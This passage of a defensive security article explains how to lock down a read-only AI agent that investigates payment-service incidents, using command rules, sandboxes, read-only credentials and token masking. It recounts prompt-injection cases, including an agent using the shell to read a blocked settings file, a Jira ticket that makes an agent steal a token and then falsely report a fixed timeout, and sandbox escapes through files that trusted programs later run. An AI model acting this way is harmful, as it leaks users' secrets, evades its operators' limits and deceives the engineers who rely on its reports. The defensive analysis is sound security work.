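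Willison reported in July 2026 that the web tool in Anthropic's Claude chat app had a similar weakness. The tool could load only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned or that appeared in a page it had already loaded. A researcher exploited the last category by setting up a website that offered the agent a series of links, then learned the user's name, home city and employer from the ones it followed. Anthropic fixed the weakness by removing that category.

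OpenAI says the check covers only leaks through the address. It doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from giving the agent harmful instructions. The check is also a poor fit for the payment-service agent, because the internal status API isn't in any public index and the operator would have to exempt it. Nobody is there to read a warning at three in the morning, either. A short destination list is simpler and stricter for this agent.

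### Keeping secrets out of reach

An agent can't leak data it never reads. The attack on the payment service worked because `kubectl describe` printed a password. An operator could write a specification for `describe` as narrow as the earlier one for `kubectl get`, or remove `describe` from the allowlist. The company could also stop putting passwords in environment variables.

Blocking one route to a secret doesn't protect it if the agent can read it another way. In the Antigravity case, the harness blocked the agent's file tools from opening a protected settings file. The agent reasoned that the shell might work and used it to print the file. This gap between rules for file tools and rules for the shell is familiar, but here an attacker had prompted the agent to look for a way around the block.

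The agent needs access to some credentials. Willison recommends that these belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. An agent whose job is to inspect production needs production credentials, but these can at least be read-only.

The logs are harder to deal with because the agent has to read them to do its job, and a payment service's log may contain customers' names, email addresses or parts of card numbers. The service can leave out or mask such details when it writes the log, but the agent could still send out any private data that remains. This defence therefore reduces the damage from a leak but doesn't replace a limit on where the agent can send data.

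### Fixing the rules before reading anything

General rules have to allow everything an agent might need for any of its tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, describe a system that narrows the rules for each task before an outsider has had a chance to influence them:

1. The operator sets base rules, such as a ban on reading login keys. No later rule can override them.
2. Before the agent uses any tool, the model reads the user's request and proposes which hosts, file paths and commands the task needs.
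3. The user reviews the proposal, edits it if necessary and confirms it.
4. ClawGuard checks every later tool call against both sets of rules and asks the user about anything they don't settle.

If a call involves several items, such as a command and two file paths, the strictest result applies to the whole call. ClawGuard also replaces recognisable secrets with placeholders in what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns.

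Setting the rules first matters because an outsider is least likely to have influenced the model before it reads any outside text. If a log line later tells the agent to contact a new host, the rules for the task won't include that host. Even if the model accepts the instruction, it can't change the rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models on six collections of attacks. In three collections, the hostile text was in web pages and local files. In one, it was in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The other two used tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding outside tools. During the tests, ClawGuard refused every call that would have needed the user's approval.

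| Where the hostile text was | Attacks prevented without ClawGuard | Attacks prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and local files (range) | 92.78–100% | 99.08–100% |
| Skills (average) | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCP tools, first collection (average) | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCP tools, second collection (average) | 75.86% | 94.21% |

The attacks in the first row are the most similar to a hostile log line. ClawGuard had little left to prevent there, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already resisted all of them without it. But the experiments used fixed collections of attacks, and Anthropic's tests show that a trained attacker can do far better. ClawGuard's rules should hold up better than a model's judgement against such an attacker, although the experiments didn't test this.

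ClawGuard makes agents somewhat less useful. On ordinary web, operating-system and coding tasks, agents achieved 87.4% of their normal performance when ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of normal. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised the average to 95.1%. The security results come from the stricter setting and may not hold when approvals are allowed, because a user could approve a harmful call.

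The payment service's rule files already have ClawGuard's main advantage, because the operator wrote them before the agent read any logs, but they are broader than a single investigation requires. An operator could prepare a narrower set for each type of alert, which would also mean nobody has to confirm the rules at night. Having the model write rules from the alert would be risky, because alerts often quote the error that triggered them, and an outsider may have written part of that error.

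Like any list of hosts, ClawGuard's rules can't stop a leak through a permitted site that outsiders can read. They also can't check whether what the agent tells its user is true.

### False reports

An attacker can use an injected instruction to control what the agent reports, without making it send or change anything. For example, the attacker could write in the payment service's log that the errors come from a known fault at the bank and will clear up by morning. If the agent repeats this as fact, the engineer on call may go back to bed while the attack continues.

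A false report can also lead a person to make a change that the read-only limits block the agent from making. For example, the log line might contain a false claim that disabling a fraud check will stop the errors. The agent can't disable the check, but it can recommend that an engineer do so, even if every command and request it made was a permitted read. The engineer has permission to make the change and may trust a recommendation from the company's own agent.

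In the ClawGuard experiments, the skill attacks that still worked against GPT-5.4 were of this general kind. Zhao and colleagues describe six cases in which a hostile skill distorted the agent's work without any suspicious tool call. One skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them, and another told it to play down risks when evaluating an AI model. The instructions looked like company policy or a style guide, so the resulting actions fitted the task. Zhao and colleagues say these failures appeared with every model, but their results show no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ClawGuard.

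False reports can also hide a leak. Willison describes an attack on Cursor in which a customer's support email automatically became a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The ticket contained instructions for the agent to find an access token, send it to an outside address, and then report only that there had been a timeout, which was now fixed. A developer who read that report would have had no reason to investigate.

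The operator can make false reports easier to catch. The harness can attach a record, which the model can't edit, of the commands and requests it ran. The agent can quote the log lines behind each conclusion and mark any text that came from outside the company. An engineer can then check the explanation against a source the outsider couldn't write to, such as the status API or the cluster's record of restarts. If the agent recommends disabling a safeguard, an engineer should do this check before anyone acts on the recommendation.

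## Enforcing read-only access below the command text

A command list checks a command's text before it runs. An operator can also set limits that apply while a program is running. To change a file or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel can refuse it. A remote service can likewise refuse to make changes for an account with read-only access. The same limits apply to a command the agent typed, a script it wrote and any program the script starts.

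### Limits on files

Suppose the payment-service agent runs a project script that overwrites a settings file, and nothing in the command's text shows this. In a sandbox that forbids writing, the attempt fails as follows:

1. The harness sets the limits and starts the shell under them.
2. The shell starts the script, which inherits the limits.
3. The script makes a system call to open the settings file for writing.
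4. The kernel checks the call against the limits and returns an error.
5. The script stops or reports the error, and the file stays as it was.

On Linux, the check in step 4 often relies on mounts, which attach storage or a folder at a particular path. A read-only mount blocks every change to the files beneath it, including deletions and new permissions. Bubblewrap, a small program that both Claude Code and Codex use, gives a command its own set of mounts. The same folder can then be writable for an engineer and read-only for the agent. The agent can't see or open a folder that bubblewrap leaves out.

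Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a process restrict itself. The process specifies which kinds of access to limit and the paths where they are still allowed, and it loses that access everywhere else. Every program it starts inherits the restriction, and none can remove it. But in the versions most systems run, Landlock can't stop a process from changing a file's permissions or owner, so it is slightly weaker than a read-only mount for this purpose.

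*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a version of Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, a filter on system calls, to block the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp, and OpenAI keeps Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap doesn't work fully. On macOS, both harnesses use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, which checks a process's operations against a profile of rules.

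Limits on writing don't protect private data. By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands read files anywhere on the computer except in a few folders. The readable files include ones that hold credentials, so the operator has to deny access to those separately. Such settings are worth testing because they don't always work as documented. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that in April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI has since documented permission profiles that can deny reads, so this may no longer be true. Running `codex sandbox linux` followed by a command that reads a denied file will show whether the read is blocked on a given machine.

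An operator can also run the whole agent in a container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a configuration that makes the container's own files and the project folder read-only, and adds two small writable areas in memory that disappear when the container stops. It also passes in a Unix socket, a file-like channel to another program, so that the agent can reach a proxy outside the container. Although the socket is on a read-only mount, the agent can still send requests through it, because a read-only mount protects files but not the programs behind sockets. An agent given the socket that controls Docker could therefore take over the host machine, even if that socket were on a read-only mount.

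### Overlays

Some programs fail if they can't write anything. `git` may try to refresh its index, and other tools try to save a cache. An overlay file system lets them write without touching the originals. It puts an empty writable layer on top of a read-only one and shows the agent the two combined. When a program changes a file, the kernel copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, the kernel adds a marker that hides the original.

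At the end of the session, the operator can inspect the upper layer, apply it to the real files, or discard it. Discarding it is the obvious default for an agent that only investigates. The upper layer is also evidence, since it lists every file the agent tried to change. The `copy` mode of Strands Shell and the trial runs of Wu and colleagues use similar ideas.

As with those trial runs, discarding the layer can't undo a change to a remote system.

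### Limits on every connection

Programs commonly read their proxy settings from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but these variables alone don't force a program to use the proxy. Anthropic notes that `fetch`, the usual way to send a web request in Node.js, ignores them by default and connects directly.

A network sandbox blocks connections that bypass the proxy. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the network system with no connection to the real one. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Programs that ignore the proxy variables, including most database drivers and plain `ssh`, then can't connect at all, even to a permitted host.

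The arrangement also closes the DNS leak from the previous section for these commands. Direct lookups fail, and the proxy looks up a name only after checking that the domain is permitted. An attacker's domain wouldn't be permitted, so the attacker's name server would never receive the lookup.

File and network limits depend on each other. In the post that introduced its sandbox, Anthropic explains that an agent without network limits could send out the keys it can read, while an agent without file limits could escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, it could add a line to a script that runs when the engineer next opens a terminal.

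By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname a program requests and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its destination behind a permitted name. The proxy also can't distinguish reading from writing. For example, `kubectl get` and `kubectl delete` connect to the same host, and allowing only the first requires either a proxy that decrypts traffic and filters by HTTP method or a credential that can only read.

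### Credentials that can only read

Kubernetes decides what an account may do from its roles. This role would cover the payment-service investigation:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: investigator
  namespace: payments
rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
    verbs: ["get", "list"]
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
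    verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

A request succeeds only if at least one rule lists both its verb and its resource. There are no deny rules, and anything the operator leaves out is forbidden. `kubectl rollout restart` works by sending a `patch` request for the deployment. No rule lists `patch`, so the cluster rejects the restart even if the agent wrote the command in a form that the filters missed or sent the request with `curl`.

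Naming the resources is safer than writing `*` for them, even when only the reading verbs are allowed. The wildcard would include secrets. It could also include a few resources that let a client run commands inside a container. The connection used to run them begins with a GET, and some versions of Kubernetes require only the `get` verb for it.

The role can't hide part of a resource, so an account that may read pods can still see any passwords in their environment variables.

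GitHub's fine-grained tokens work in much the same way. A token with read access to pull requests in one repository is enough for `gh pr view`, and GitHub rejects requests to merge or close anything with it. The status API can enforce read-only access this way only if its developers built separate read and write permissions, which small internal services often lack.

If the investigation also needed payment records, the operator could create a database role and grant it `SELECT`, the permission to read, on a few tables. In PostgreSQL, this is safer than marking the agent's session read-only, because the agent can usually turn that setting off. A role with only `SELECT` can still cause writes, because a query can call functions stored in the database, and some of these run with their owner's permissions and can write. Similarly, a web page can delete something in response to a GET request.

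A read-only credential helps only if the agent can't find a stronger one. The agent in the PocketOS accident used a token from an unrelated file, so limiting its login would have made little difference. It is therefore much better to run the payment-service agent in a fresh container with nothing else in it than on an engineer's laptop.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Even a read-only token is worth stealing, because an outsider could use it to read the company's logs for weeks. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the token instead. Claude Code calls its version masking, and it works like this for an environment variable:

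1. Before a command starts, Claude Code replaces the token in its environment with a placeholder created for that session.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request, as it would with a real token.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that the destination may receive the token.
4. It swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request.

If an injected instruction gets the agent to print or send the variable, the outsider receives only the placeholder. The operator should list the permitted destinations for each token, because otherwise the proxy will usually insert the token into requests to every allowed domain.

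To mask a token inside a file, the operator writes a pattern that finds it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, but setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` prevents this. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file, so a program that needs the file to log in won't work in the sandbox.

The proxy has to decrypt traffic, so it doesn't work for clusters where `kubectl` proves its identity with a certificate. For such cases, Anthropic describes a custom tool that runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated request. The agent might ask this tool for the last hundred log lines and receive only those lines. The developer has to build a tool for each kind of lookup.

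Neither method reduces what the credential can do. If the proxy adds a token that can delete deployments, the agent can delete deployments without seeing the token.

### How Codex and Claude Code divide the work

Both harnesses combine command rules with a sandbox, but the two parts fit together differently:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No |
| Where can a sandboxed command write? | Nowhere in read-only mode | The working folder and a temporary folder, unless the operator denies them |
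| What does an allow rule do? | Runs the command outside the sandbox | Runs the command without a prompt, and also approves a retry outside the sandbox |
| What if the machine can't enforce the sandbox? | Refuses policies it can't enforce | Runs commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is on |
| What does the sandbox not cover? | App connectors, MCP servers, browser and computer use, and approved exceptions | File tools, `WebFetch`, MCP servers, hooks and computer use |

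The last row matters because an agent may have another way to do what the sandbox blocks. In Claude Code, denying sandboxed commands access to a folder doesn't stop the `Read` tool from opening it, and the list of permitted domains doesn't apply to `WebFetch`, so the permission rules have to cover those tools. By contrast, Anthropic points out that a container or virtual machine encloses the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

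Codex can ask for approval when a connected app's tool is marked as having side effects. This relies on the developer to mark the tool correctly, much as a method filter relies on the server to treat GET as a read.

The earlier Codex file for the payment service made `kubectl` and `gh` exemptions from the sandbox, because the sandbox would have cut them off from the network. With a read-only account in place, the operator can take a better approach. A permission profile can keep both programs inside the sandbox and open the network to just the hosts they need:

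```toml
default_permissions = "investigate"
approval_policy = "never"

[permissions.investigate.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.kube/config" = "read"

[permissions.investigate.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"

[permissions.investigate.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.investigate.network.domains]
"cluster.acme.example" = "allow"
"api.github.com" = "allow"
"status.acme.example" = "allow"
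```

The operator has to remove the two allow rules, which would still let `kubectl` and `gh` run outside the sandbox, and the old `sandbox_mode` line, which makes Codex ignore the profile. If the cluster or the status API has a private network address, the profile also needs `allow_local_binding = true`, because Codex otherwise blocks names that resolve to private addresses.

Every `kubectl` command, including a restart, can now reach the cluster, but the agent's account can't carry out the restart. Pipelines that Codex previously cut off from the cluster, such as the one that discards error messages, should also work. In effect, the operator has moved the decision about what counts as a read from the command's text to the cluster, which has the information needed to make it.

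In Claude Code, turning on the sandbox can weaken the command rules. A setting called `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed`, which is on by default, approves most sandboxed commands without consulting the allowlist. It operates independently of most permission modes, and Anthropic's list of exceptions doesn't include `dontAsk`. So if an operator added the sandbox to the earlier rule file and permitted the cluster's domain, an unlisted restart could run where `dontAsk` used to refuse it. These settings keep both layers:

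```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyWrite": ["/srv/investigation"] },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": [
        "cluster.acme.example",
        "api.github.com",
        "status.acme.example"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

`allowUnsandboxedCommands` has to be off because the allow rule for `kubectl get` would otherwise also approve a retry outside the sandbox. `denyWrite` lists the folder where the agent starts because that folder would be writable by default. On macOS, programs written in Go, such as `gh`, may fail to verify encrypted connections inside the sandbox, so Linux is the easier choice for this agent.

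### What command lists still add

The evidence on denylists and parsers supports Anthropic's warning that a deny rule isn't a security boundary, but dropping the lists would still be a mistake.

A rule can express the operator's purpose for a particular command. OpenAI's own rule for `kubectl` carries the note "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." A sandbox that controls paths and hosts can't express that purpose or distinguish viewing a pull request from merging one.

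Rules also produce more informative refusals. In Codex, a rule's `justification` can appear in the rejection message, and OpenAI recommends using it to suggest an alternative. The agent in the earlier example would learn that secrets are off limits and that it should use the service's logs. A sandbox often returns only the kernel's error. When a program that ignores the proxy tries to connect from Claude Code's sandbox, the failure can look like an unreachable network or a name that doesn't resolve. An agent investigating an outage might then report the sandbox's refusal as the cause.

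Sandboxes aren't available on some machines. Claude Code's doesn't run on native Windows, and a restriction on some Ubuntu systems blocks bubblewrap until an administrator changes it. OpenAI warns that Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside Docker if the container blocks the features it needs. A container can provide the limits instead, but a team that can't set one up has only the lists to rely on.

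Lists can also be easier to administer. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that nobody can override a deny rule in the administrator's settings, but that users can widen the sandbox's read access by adding their own paths. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents this, but administrators have to know about it.

Even so, an operator with only a day for this work should probably start by giving the agent read-only credentials, since their limits still apply when both the filter and the local sandbox fail.

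### What these controls don't stop

A local sandbox can't protect a remote system from an agent whose credentials allow it to change that system. `kubectl delete` doesn't need to write local files, and it contacts only the cluster, which the agent must be able to reach, so limits on file writes and network destinations won't stop it.

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported a different problem with sandboxes that allow writing in the project folder. The agent writes a file inside the sandbox, and a trusted program outside it later reads the file and acts on it with the user's full access. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the problem affected Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Three vendors issued fixes, The Next Web reports, while Google downgraded the two reports about its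 products.

Claude Code wasn't among the four, but its sandbox faces the same risk. It blocks writes to a list of files that other programs load as settings or code, such as git's hooks, shell startup files and its own configuration. Like any denylist, this one can miss files, such as one that a new editor extension loads. OpenAI advises more generally that scripts, build steps and shared folders be treated as sensitive, since people and tools may run their contents later.

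A read-only agent can largely avoid this problem if it can't write to any folder that an outside program uses. The usual default of letting an agent write in its project is therefore wrong for this job, even when nobody would mind a few stray files. An overlay is also safe as long as the operator discards it, but applying its changes brings the risk back.

Containers and local sandboxes share the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug may escape. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a separate program, but according to Anthropic, this makes work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. For an agent that mostly runs `kubectl`, the overhead of either is acceptable,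 though an attacker is more likely to use a forgotten token than a kernel exploit.

### Which layer stops what

The payment-service agent now has four layers. The command rules are those from the earlier Claude Code file, with the settings above. The file limits make its folders read-only and hide login keys. The network limits permit three hosts, and the credentials can only read. This is how each layer handles the outcomes the operator wants to prevent:

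| Unwanted outcome | Command rules | File limits | Network limits | Read-only credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting or deleting something in the cluster | Stop it if they parse the command correctly | No | No, the cluster is a permitted host | Stop it |
| Merging or closing a pull request | Stop it if they parse the command correctly | No | Only with rules for the request's contents | Stop it |
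| Creating an incident through the status API | Stop it while `curl` stays unlisted | No | Only with method and path rules | Stop it if the API has read-only tokens |
| Changing files on the agent's machine | Stop most attempts | Stop it | No | No |
| Reading the cluster's stored secrets | Stop only the forms they list | No | No | Stop it |
| Reading a password in a pod's description | Only with a narrower rule for `describe` | No | No | No, the role has to allow reading pods |
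| Reading login keys on the agent's machine | Stop some programs | Stop it for denied paths | No | No, but a proxy can keep the agent's own token elsewhere |
| Sending logs to an unlisted host | Stop it while web programs stay unlisted | No | Stop it for sandboxed commands | No |
| Sending logs out through a permitted host | Stop most attempts | No | Only with rules for the request's contents | Not if the attacker supplies a token |
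| Giving the engineer a false report | No | No | No | No |

In the ninth row, an injected instruction could include a GitHub token from the attacker's own account, which the agent would use instead of the company's read-only token. A decrypting proxy that permits only GraphQL queries would block the post. The proxy could also reject any token except its own placeholder, if its software supports such a rule.

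The company can fix the pod-description row by changing the service instead of the agent. If it moves the password into a Kubernetes secret, the pod's record contains only a reference to that secret, and the agent's role doesn't allow it to read the secret itself.
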